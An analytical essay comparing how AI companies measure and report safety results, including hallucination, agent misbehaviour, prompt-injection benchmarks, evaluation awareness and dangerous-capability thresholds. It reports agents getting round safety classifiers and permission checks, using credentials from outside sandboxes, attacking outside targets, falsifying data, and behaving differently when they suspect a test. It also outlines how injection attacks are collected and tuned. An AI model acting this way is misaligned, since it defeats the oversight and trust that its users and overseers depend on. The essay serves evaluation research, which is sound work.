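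According to Anthropic's cards, Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net accuracy was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but hallucinated slightly more. In both cases, whether the newer model is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

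The length of the answers also affects the rate. OpenAI reports the share of responses that contain any factual error. Suppose each statement a model makes has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A response with 20 statements then has about an 18% chance of containing an error. A model that gives longer answers can therefore have a much worse rate than another model even if its individual statements are equally reliable.

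OpenAI also reports how often a model repeats the specific error that a user had flagged. A model that avoids that error but makes a different one in the same response would fail the first measure and pass the second.

### Misbehaviour by agents

Rates of misbehaviour are even harder to compare, because companies use different denominators. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks during internal use, and very rarely launched other agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single model output, and an agent may produce many during one task.

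*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports results for the later Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain an agent. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios.

OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff and had GPT-6 Astra write a new final turn for each, with another AI model simulating the software tools. A monitor flagged 34 of these turns, or 0.063%, for misbehaviour at severity 3 or above. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

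| Model | Rate | What counts | Divided by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5.1 | Below 0.01% | Workarounds that monitoring caught | Completions in internal use |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | Use of outside credentials or files | Scenarios in a weakened sandbox |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.063% | Flags at severity 3 or above | Simulated final turns of coding tasks |

Mythos 5.2's reported misbehavior rate can't validly be compared with Astra's or Mythos 5.1's, though at face value it is about 50 times Astra's and at least 300 times Mythos 5.1's.

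The rates differ partly because the model has more opportunities to break a restriction in some settings than in others. Every scenario in the sandbox test gives the model a chance to get out, whereas most completions in ordinary work involve no restriction worth breaking. If one completion in 310 offered such a chance and the model took it 3.1% of the time, its rate per completion would be 0.01%. The highest and lowest figures in the table could therefore describe the same behaviour, but we would need to know how often the chance arises to convert one into the other.

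The rate also depends on the unit counted, as it does for per-attempt and per-scenario attack rates. If a model is given 1,000 tasks and produces 200 completions for each, a rate of 0.01% per completion means 20 bad completions. These could be in 20 different tasks, which is 2% of tasks, or all in one task, which is 0.1%. OpenAI uses another unit, testing only the final turn of each task, so it would miss anything a model did wrong earlier.

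A monitor also counts only what it detects. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the simulation by judging the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Astra received 34 serious flags and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, so Astra appears to misbehave about half as often. However, OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought. If the monitor caught Astra's misbehaviour less than half as reliably as Sol's, that could explain the entire difference. That seems unlikely, since Astra also did better in tests based on its actions, but less reliable detection could explain some of the difference.

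Finally, companies have to decide how serious an action must be before it counts. Besides the 34 serious flags, Astra received minor flags (severity 1 or 2) in 13.62% of the simulated tasks, more than 200 times the serious rate. Sol's rate for minor flags was 19.46%. Astra therefore improved on Sol by 53% if we count serious flags and by 30% if we count minor ones. Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, so a company that counted only that behaviour as misbehaviour would have reported that the new model was worse.

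OpenAI's card for Astra includes several other misbehaviour rates, some from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. The size of Astra's advantage depends heavily on which rate a reader uses.

| What counts as misbehaviour | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious flags in simulated coding tasks | 0.063% | 0.135% |
| Falsifying data labels in Apollo's simulated research task | 0.17% | 36% |
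| Unintended outcomes in office tasks, without special instructions | 3.4% | 18.8% |
| Trying to get around a warning at work | 19% | 64% |

Astra's misbehaviour rate is about half of Sol's in the first row and about 1/200 of Sol's in the second. The rows cover different situations, so the rates should differ, but someone might quote one of them as the model's overall misbehaviour rate.

Even within a single table, the rates for the office tasks seem to have different denominators. Astra's overall rate of bad outcomes is 3.4%, but its rate of unauthorized transactions is 6.8%. One type of bad outcome can't be more common than all types together if both rates cover the same tasks. OpenAI must have divided the transactions by a smaller number of tasks, presumably those in which the model could buy something.

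Testers may also disagree about whether an agent has misbehaved if nobody told it not to do something. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. A tester who expects a model to respect unstated limits would report 12%, while one who counts only broken instructions would report 0.4%.

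Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, has the same problem. In Anthropic's automated audit, an AI judge scored Mythos 5.2's transcripts for this awareness from 1 to 10, and 43% scored 6 or higher. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that it is unclear how common the awareness itself is. A transcript reaches 6 only if the awareness appears to shape something the model does. Transcripts in which the model noticed the test but acted no differently can score from 2 to 5, so the 43% excludes them.

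Apollo instead counted how often Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested, and found that it did so in 50.6% of cases at the highest reasoning effort. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, the rate for Astra was 9.6%. We can't tell from these figures whether Astra or Mythos 5.2 is more aware of being tested.

### When different definitions are justified

Companies can reasonably reply that their definitions differ because their products and policies do. OpenAI needs a separate standard for teenagers because they use ChatGPT, whereas Anthropic limits claude.ai to adults. Fable and Mythos are a clearer case, because vetted biologists and security researchers can get help from Mythos that Fable is supposed to refuse. A grader that applied Fable's rules to Mythos would count much of this legitimate help as a failure.

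This reply is convincing when two companies want different responses to the same request. Each company should then test its product against its own policy, and the result will be useful to a buyer who has read that policy and agrees with it. But it won't show which product is safer, because a company that forbids very little could get a perfect score.

The reply is much weaker when companies want the same behaviour but count it differently. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants an agent to use credentials that nobody gave it, so differences in their policies don't explain why one company divides by completions and the other by simulated tasks. A company may have practical reasons for its choice, such as what its monitoring system records, but it can still publish the raw counts as well.

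The timing of a definition also matters. If a company decides after a test that some apparent failures were acceptable, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is applying a policy or improving its score. Anthropic's treatment of the patched software flaw largely avoids this problem, because the company had announced in July that Opus 5 could look for vulnerabilities in source code, more than a month before it published Fable 5.1's results.

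## Why can the same benchmark or the same model give different results?

Even with agreed definitions, two companies could get different rates by running different tests. Results from a shared benchmark can also be hard to compare. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra both report results from an indirect prompt injection benchmark run by Gray Swan, which makes the Shade attacker. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and against Astra in 8.5%. But the companies reported different versions of the benchmark and tested their models in different set-ups, so these rates don't establish that Opus 5 is about four times as robust.

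### One benchmark in three cards

The benchmark grew out of public competitions in which people try to trick AI agents. Gray Swan takes the attacks that worked, removes duplicates and keeps those that also work well on other models. It then runs these attacks in scenarios involving coding, computer use and other software tools. The attacks are meant to make the agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or making a payment. The July version had 1,130 attacks for 28 scenarios, or about 40 per scenario. The 15 attempts therefore use ready-made attacks, and no one adapts them after a failure.

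Anthropic reported a larger version in September, in its card for Fable 5.1. The table gives success rates within 15 attempts.

| | Anthropic, July | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks | 1,130 | 1,810 | 1,804 |
| Set-up of the company's own model | No added safeguards | Safeguards enabled | General blocking classifiers, but no protection specific to prompt injection |
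| Company's own models | Opus 5: 2.0% | Astra: 8.5% | Opus 5: 4.8%; Fable 5.1: 1.0% |
| Other results | GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | Best rival, Gemini 3.7 Flash: 9.2% |

Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded more than twice as often in September as in July, and this seems to be mainly because the test changed. Anthropic's September results cover nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. If attacks still succeeded 2.0% of the time in the 28 old scenarios, they must have succeeded about 13.5% of the time in the nine new ones. Anthropic also began requiring outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on. When one of these classifiers is triggered, an older model can answer instead of the one being tested.

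The two September versions are the fairest to compare, because they have almost the same number of attacks and both draw on competitions from the first two quarters of 2026. On these figures, Astra's rate is 1.8 times that of Opus 5, not four times. Fable 5.1 still does much better than Astra. The set-up probably favoured Astra, which had its safeguards on, while the Claude models had no protection specific to prompt injection. This suggests that Fable 5.1 resists these attacks better, though I would not put much weight on the exact ratio.

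Rival models in Anthropic's charts ran on public endpoints, the interfaces open to any developer. Anthropic warns that these "may or may not include additional safeguards", so the size of Claude's lead is hard to interpret, as in Gray Swan's one-week contest.

Readers can easily miss this warning. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's paragraph of results, including the statement that attacks on Sol were ten times as likely to succeed as attacks on Opus 5, but leaves out the paragraph before it, which contains the warning. The factor of ten also depends on the July attacks. It falls to 5.6 with OpenAI's September figure for Sol and Anthropic's for Opus 5.

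Two models' averages can also cover different parts of a test. In September, Gray Swan did not test Qwen 3.8 on scenarios where the agent operates a graphical interface. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came from those scenarios, where its attack success rate was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. Without them, Fable 5.1's overall rate would have been below 0.3% instead of 1.0%.

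### One model with five scores

GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far apart the results for a single model can be.

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Reported by | Attacks that succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known attacks on connectors | OpenAI, August | 0.0% |
| OpenAI's automated attacks, per query | OpenAI, September | 3.77% |
| Gray Swan, one attempt | Anthropic, July | 3.1% |
| Gray Swan, 15 attempts | Anthropic, July | 20.0% |
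| Gray Swan, 15 attempts, more attacks | OpenAI, September | 27.0% |

OpenAI publishes the second result as a robustness score of 96.23%, while the other card reports that the model gave way in 20% of cases. Most of the difference disappears when we compare single attempts, where the failure rates are 3.77% and 3.1%. The attacks were different, so the close match may be partly a coincidence.

The number of attempts can't explain everything, because the two tests also rank OpenAI's models differently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, indirect attacks had success rates of 3.77% against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% against the family's other two models, Terra and Luna. In Gray Swan's test with 15 attempts, the rates were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. Luna was therefore the most robust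 of the three in OpenAI's tests but the least robust in Gray Swan's. One possible explanation is that all three learned to resist OpenAI's attacks, but the less capable models didn't generalize as well to attacks developed by others.

The name "GPT-5.6 Sol" also covers more than one model. In August, OpenAI put an updated Sol into ChatGPT but kept the July version in its coding product, Codex, and in ChatGPT Work. The connectors result is for the August version at the lowest reasoning setting, which OpenAI uses for safety tests because most ChatGPT use happens at that level. Gray Swan tested the July version with extended thinking. OpenAI also warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models, so some of the rise from 20.0% to 27.0% could be due to a change in Sol.

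A result reported for one model can mostly reflect another model's behavior. In Anthropic's September coding test with the Shade attacker, 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, but a cybersecurity classifier had sent 95% of the requests to Claude Opus 4.8 to answer instead. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% figure is useful to customers, because Anthropic's products make the same substitution, but it is almost no help in judging Fable 5.1's own robustness.

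### How the choice of attacks changes the rate

The competitions behind the benchmark also produce success rates, which are much lower. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a competition in which 464 people attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

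Anthropic's launch chart shows a rate of 4.7% for single attacks on Opus 4.5, more than nine times the competition rate. The 4.7% figure, also reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, comes from an older Gray Swan benchmark called Agent Red Teaming.

The main reason is how the attacks are selected. A competition counts every attempt, including weak early ones, while a benchmark keeps only strong attacks. Suppose testers run 1,000 attacks on every model. Five succeed against model A, and 100 succeed against at least one model. If the testers keep only those 100, model A's attack success rate rises from 0.5% to 5% without any change in the model.

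Dziemian and colleagues measured this effect by taking 2,679 attacks that had worked in the competition and running them against every model. Selecting for successful attacks raised the attack success rate about fivefold for both Opus 4.5 (from 0.5% to 2.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 8.5% to 45%).

That still leaves a gap between 2.5% and 4.7%. The two benchmarks have different scenarios, and the older one didn't require the agent to hide what it had done. When attackers in the competition got Opus 4.5 to take the harmful action, its final reply also hid the action well enough to pass the check only about 24% of the time, compared with about 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without that check, the competition rates would have been about 2% for Opus 4.5 and about 16% for Gemini. Gemini would then have looked about eight times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5, instead of 17 times.

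The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per submission. Participants could try an attack and look at the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

A benchmark's results also depend on which models its attacks originally worked on. The set included 44 attacks that had originally worked on Opus 4.5, and these succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had originally worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks on vulnerable models are easier to find, so they make up most of the set. A benchmark with a larger share of attacks that worked on robust models would give higher attack success rates, especially for the models at the top of the ranking.

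Attacks developed against a particular model tend to exploit that model's weaknesses. In July, Anthropic marked Gemini 3.1 Pro's result as not directly comparable because the model had been a target in the competition that supplied the attacks. In September, Anthropic left out all models that had been targets. As with OpenAI's jailbreak prompts, the newest model has an advantage because nobody has yet developed attacks against it. Leaving out the older targets makes the chart fairer but removes some comparisons that would show progress over time.

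Stored attacks don't work reliably even on the models they originally beat. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks on the Claude and GPT models that had supplied them, at least half succeeded again, but many didn't. A model's settings also affect its results. On Kimi K2, 30% of the selected attacks succeeded with thinking and 35% without it. Most models in the competition ran without thinking. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst result even though it was one of the three that ran with thinking, which might have been expected to help it.

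### Training on attacks like those in the test

A model can do well on a benchmark because its developer trained it on similar attacks. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) explains that, after the competition, developers received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models (those that anyone can download). Gray Swan wanted them to use these attacks to train defences, and it held back the rest to keep the benchmark useful. This is a sensible compromise, since withholding everything would leave known weaknesses in place, but it means that developers had some of the test material.

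OpenAI's internal prompt injection test is even closer to Astra's training, because it uses GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI trained Astra to resist. From Sol to Astra, the failure rate on this test fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18. On Gray Swan's benchmark, it fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of about three. The different number of attempts explains little of the difference between these factors, because a rough conversion to single attempts raises the Gray Swan factor only to about 3.5.

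We would expect this pattern if Astra had partly learned its training opponent's usual attacks, but Gray Swan's attacks may also be harder to train against. Either way, the threefold improvement is probably a better guide to how Astra will handle an unfamiliar attacker.

GPT-Red is still a strong attacker on unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI ran it against GPT-5.1 on an internal copy of Gray Swan's competition, with scenarios and goals that differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. A low human success rate may therefore reflect the limits of the people who took part.

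OpenAI partly addresses this problem by taking half of its fixed jailbreak prompts from a held-out attacker. It also used held-out attackers in a test with longer conversations, and Astra improved there too. For the fixed prompts, the score on the held-out half is more informative than the combined score, because a combined 98% could mean 100% on familiar attacks and 96% on new ones.

Training an attacker on the test scenarios can also make models look less robust. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of the Shade attacker for longer, on more varied attacks and on the same 40 coding scenarios it would later attack. The success rate per attempt against Opus 5, with thinking and without Anthropic's prompt injection probes, rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. For Fable 5.1 it rose from 9.26% to 56.87%, mostly or entirely through answers from substitute models. Opus 5 looked more robust than Fable 5.1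 against the old attacker but less robust against the new one. Anthropic calls the new version a useful stress test but says it doesn't represent the real-world threat it expects, because real attackers rarely get to practise on their exact target.

### Retired and corrected tests

Developers retire tests that have become too easy. Anthropic stopped reporting Agent Red Teaming because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. OpenAI dropped its connectors test from the Astra card for the same reason, a month after reporting a perfect score for Sol. These decisions are reasonable, but a buyer who had followed the connectors test through GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 can't see Astra's result on it.

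A test can also change while keeping its name. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 refused 89.00% of malicious requests in Claude Code, its coding product. In September, it reported 83.6%. Both cards describe 61 malicious prompts with ten runs each, and Anthropic again attributes the differences to updates. After the updates, Opus 5's refusal rate was 5.4 points lower and Sonnet 5's was 1.7 points lower, while Mythos 5's was about half a point higher.

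Therefore, no single adjustment can convert July's figures to September's. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable, and the same applies to Anthropic's scores.

Some published figures turn out to be wrong. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, 19 days after publishing them, because it had configured the test incorrectly. Gray Swan found that its tests of Claude 5 models "without thinking" had in fact used thinking, because a default setting had changed. In the corrected computer-use test, without probes, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.18% of the time with thinking and 3.57% without it. Mislabelling of this kind could therefore make the model look about 20 times as robust without thinking as it is. Both companies published corrections, but people who had already copied the old figures may never see them.

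### When a model suspects a test

Two models can take the same test under different conditions if one is more likely to recognize it as a test. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's figure is 43%, but it uses a narrower definition, so the two figures are compatible.

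If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its measured failure rate is a mixture:

measured rate = a × (failure rate when suspicious) + (1 − a) × (failure rate when not suspicious)

where a is the share of trials in which the model suspects a test. Suppose two models each fail 1% of the time when suspicious and 10% of the time otherwise. If the first is suspicious in 96% of trials, its measured rate is 1.36%. If the second is suspicious in 10% of trials, its measured rate is 9.1%. The first looks almost seven times safer, but both would fail equally often in ordinary use if neither suspected a test there.

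The example assumes that suspicion changes behaviour, and it may not. It is also hard to measure a, because models don't always write down their suspicions. Anthropic found signs in Mythos 5.1's internal activity that the model sometimes recognized an evaluation without saying so. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the model's card to say that readers should interpret the absence of failures alongside its findings on evaluation awareness. The advice is sound, but readers can't use it to correct the figures unless they know how the model behaves when it isn't suspicious.

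### How much of a gap could be chance?

Even if two companies solved all these problems, some difference between their results would be due to luck. The usual measure of this is the standard error. For a rate p measured in n independent trials, it is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A gap between two rates is hard to explain by chance if it is more than about twice its own standard error. In Anthropic's July chart, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Meta's Muse Spark in 16.5% of cases and against OpenAI's Sol in 20.0%. Muse Spark appears to be better by 3.5 points. If we treat the 28 scenarios as the trials, the calculation is:

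- Muse Spark: √(0.165 × 0.835 / 28) = 7.0 points
- Sol: √(0.200 × 0.800 / 28) = 7.6 points
- Gap between them: √(7.0² + 7.6²) = 10.3 points

The gap is only a third of its standard error, so these figures don't show which model is more robust.

The 40 or so attacks in each scenario share the same task, so they provide less evidence than 40 separate scenarios would about how a model will do elsewhere. Using the 1,130 attacks as n would therefore give too small a standard error for the gap (1.6 points) and wrongly make Muse Spark's lead look convincing.

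The standard error of 10.3 points is a cautious estimate because it assumes the largest possible variation between scenarios and doesn't account for both models facing the same scenarios, which cancels out some of the luck. Results for each scenario would allow a more precise calculation, but the standard error would have to be about a sixth as large for a 3.5-point gap to be convincing.

Opus 5's lead over Sol is more reliable. The gap is 18.0 points, with a standard error of 8.0 points calculated in the same cautious way. The formula is rough for rates as low as Opus 5's 2.0%, but the lead is probably not due to chance. By contrast, in Anthropic's own computer-use test with thinking, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5. Anthropic says this difference can't be distinguished from noise, which is right, since the gap of three successes has a standard error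 of about 2.6.

A very large sample can make a result look more certain than it is. Dziemian and colleagues report that 4.82% of attempts succeeded in tool-use scenarios, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is narrow because there were so many attempts, but it accounts only for chance variation between attempts. Participants also chose which models and scenarios to attack and reused ideas that had worked, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results. A competition with different people could easily produce a rate outside that interval, even with the same models and scenarios.

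## Can companies' findings on dangerous capabilities be compared?

Companies' verdicts on dangerous capabilities can look alike and still be hard to compare. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "High" but not "Critical" for biological and chemical weapons, and Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 but not CB-2. Each model passed its maker's first threshold but not its second. The two may well be equally dangerous, but the verdicts are weak evidence of it because each company wrote its own thresholds and chose its own tests.

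### From a score to a verdict

OpenAI's biological assessment of Astra shows how a company draws a conclusion from test scores. OpenAI first defines a threshold in words. A model reaches High, roughly, if it could help a novice make a known weapon. OpenAI considers a lack of practical laboratory skill the main obstacle for a novice, and it uses four question-and-answer tests to measure how much of that skill the model can supply. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" based on how well human experts do.

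Astra scored above three of the four indicative thresholds. OpenAI considered this along with red-teaming, outside tests and earlier laboratory studies and, as a precaution, decided to treat the model as High. The card gives no rule for how many of the four tests a model must pass.

The evidence for "not Critical" is of a different kind and comes from four tests of biological design, all of which Astra failed. OpenAI set the pass marks for three of them partly through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says these marks are difficult to set. On the fourth test, Astra came fairly close, scoring 0.528 against a pass mark of 0.600. A different group of experts could have chosen a lower mark.

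For cyberattacks, OpenAI relied more on expert judgment. On August 7, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. By September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* stated that the model meets the threshold. Only the second statement requires positive evidence, since a company may be unable to rule out a capability just because it hasn't tested the model enough.

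OpenAI's experts watched Astra, without guidance, find and exploit unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. One of OpenAI's two alternative conditions for Critical is that a model can develop such exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's verdict seems reasonable, but another company could have stayed with "cannot rule out" given the same results.

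### Three versions of one threshold

All three leading American developers have a threshold for a model's ability to help people with limited expertise or resources cause harm with chemical or biological weapons. The table compares the wording in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | OpenAI: High | Anthropic: non-novel weapons | Google: CBRN uplift level 1 |
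| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who gets help | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What they can do with it | Create known biological or chemical threats | Create or obtain weapons, and deploy them | Cause additional expected harm in set scenarios, which can also be radiological or nuclear |
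| Scale of harm | Not part of the threshold's wording | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Severe |
| Compared with | Tools available in 2021 | Not stated | No generative AI |
| Date of this version | April 2025 | July 2026 | April 2026 |

If testers found that a model helps a biology graduate make a known agent but gives little help with using it to cause mass casualties, the model would probably meet OpenAI's High threshold. It might not meet Anthropic's, which also considers help with using the agent and the potential for catastrophe. Google would have to judge how much the expected harm had risen, which also depends on how likely anyone is to try to cause it. Google might place the model only at a lower level, which it introduced in April for harm that is significant but not severe.

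Companies also use different baselines to judge how much danger a model adds. OpenAI and Google both compare what people can do with the model to what they could do without capable chatbots, using tools such as a search engine. For its higher threshold, on novel weapons, Anthropic compares it to what people could do with the best AI models of 2023. A new model adds less to those models than to a search engine, so it is less likely to count as dangerous under this baseline.

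Some verdicts have no counterpart at other companies. Google's framework has no second, higher level for these weapons, so "not Critical" and "below CB-2" can't be matched with anything from Google. Anthropic tests for cyber skills, but its policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. So the fact that Astra is rated Critical for cybersecurity and no Claude model has an equivalent label doesn't show that Claude is less capable.

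The companies also respond differently when a model does well on a test. Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to give a warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. If a model reaches a threshold but Google judges it still far from that level, Google may adjust the threshold. With similar evidence, OpenAI might classify the model as High as a precaution. Adjusting the threshold can be reasonable, because a test that every new model passes is no longer useful as a warning. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four High tests for this reason.

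Companies also change their wording over time. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, though the Astra card still used the 2025 wording in September. Even one company's verdicts may not be comparable if they come from before and after such a change.

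Google and Anthropic are fairly open about these problems. Google writes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic warns that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

### How hard the testers tried

Capability tests measure what a model could do at its best, while safety tests usually measure what it tends to do. Capability results therefore depend on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability. A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers didn't try hard enough, so OpenAI describes its capability results as a "lower bound".

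The simplest form of elicitation is giving the model more tries. On Irregular's test of long cyberattacks, Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six of ten, with an average of 27%. Astra therefore looks 1.5 times as capable as Sol by the number of challenges solved, but 2.2 times as capable by average success rate. OpenAI's card also scores attempts in different ways. One cyber test combines a model's results over five attempts, and another reports both single attempts and the best of four.

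Testers can also ask a question many times and take the most common answer. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and each answer is independent, a vote over 11 answers would be right about 75% of the time. If the model were right only 40% of the time, the vote would be right only about 25% of the time. Voting therefore helps only on yes-or-no questions that the model answers correctly more than half the time.

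Human baselines can also involve voting. In its test of tacit knowledge (practical knowledge that people rarely write down), OpenAI based the 80% pass mark on the experts' most common answer to each question. In the other three High tests, it set the pass mark at a score that only about one expert in five would beat. "Expert level" therefore refers to a group's most common answers in one test and to a strong individual's score in the others.

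Results also depend on the tools and time a model is given. For the browser attack, Astra had web access and could direct up to 64 other agents. In another cyber test, OpenAI kept the model offline and prevented it from installing software, partly to stop it from cheating. OpenAI also used a shorter version of a test of AI research skills, with a limit of five hours instead of ten. A company that allowed the full ten hours would probably report a higher score for the same model.

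Even the answer format of a test can hide progress. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) give an example in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* OpenAI tested its o3 model on virology questions with one correct choice each, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which developed the questions, later tested both models in a harder format where they had to find every correct statement. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

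OpenAI has since adopted the harder format. Astra scored 55.78% in it, about 12 points higher than o3 in the same format. But o3's 59% in the 2025 card was for the easier format, so a reader who compared it with Astra's score in the 2026 card would think that the newer model knew slightly less virology.

Companies haven't always tested their models as thoroughly as they intended. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had run some of its tests without basic techniques, such as generating several answers and keeping the best, or having the model reason step by step. It believed there was a low risk that it had seriously underestimated its models.

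Finally, testers can use a "helpful-only" version of a model, which the developer has trained not to refuse. OpenAI did this for the Critical biological tests because it trains its released models to refuse in some of these areas. The helpful-only version doesn't always do better. It scored 0.35 on one protein test, below ordinary Astra's 0.40, and 0.45 on another design test, above ordinary Astra's 0.42. OpenAI published both results, which is helpful because a company that tested only one version could have missed the better score.

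### What should testers do with refusals?

If testers use an ordinary model, they have to decide how to score the questions it refuses. Suppose a model gets 100 tasks, solves 40, refuses 30 and fails 30. There are three reasonable scores:

- Refusals count as failures: 40 / 100 = 40%
- Refusals are left out: 40 / (100 − 30) = 57%
- Refusals count as successes: (40 + 30) / 100 = 70%

The first score measures what a user would get by asking directly, so it is useful for someone who wants to know how the product behaves. But it underestimates what the model can do, and an attacker might be able to use the model's full ability by jailbreaking or stealing it.

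Leaving refusals out gives a fair estimate if the refused tasks are about as hard as the others, but they may not be. A model might refuse the most specialized questions, which it would also be most likely to get wrong, and the score would then be too high.

OpenAI counts refusals as successes in its High biological tests to get what it calls a "conservative upper bound". This makes sense for a company deciding whether it needs stronger protections, because refusals can't make the model look less capable than it is. But it works badly for comparing models, because a model that refused every question would score 100%, and a new model can appear more capable just because it refuses more often. OpenAI says increased refusals explain most of the large jumps in some of Astra's adjusted scores.

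The next table shows Astra's scores under all three rules. OpenAI published the first and last scores for each test, and the middle one can be calculated from those two if none of the refusals had already earned credit.

| High-level test | Pass mark | Refusals as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals as successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
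| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |

The choice of rule changes the outcome of only the tacit knowledge test. The test has 60 questions, and Astra's two published scores imply 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. To reach 80%, Astra would have needed to know the answers to 10 of the 16 questions it refused. It answered 86% of the 44 questions it attempted correctly, so it probably would have passed.

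This one test could still change a verdict, even with the same answers from the model. If a company required a model to pass more than half of the tests to be rated High, Astra would fall short when refusals count as failures, because it would pass only two of the four. Under either of the other rules, it would pass three and be rated High.

OpenAI's card alone contains results scored under different rules. SecureBio, which tested a pre-release version of Astra for the card, excludes refusals and reports 57.8% on the virology test. OpenAI's adjusted score is 63.1%. Roughly half the gap disappears when both scores exclude refusals. The rest could easily be due to chance or to differences between the two versions.

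OpenAI's descriptions of these figures are also in some tension. The 90% for tacit knowledge is an upper bound with respect to refusals but a lower bound with respect to elicitation, since better prompting might have corrected some of the six wrong answers. It is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on Astra's full ability.

### What the 2025 reports left out

In October 2025, Reed and two colleagues checked how much companies reveal about choices like these. They used STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that they had all helped to write. It has 28 items, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders. They examined the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time.

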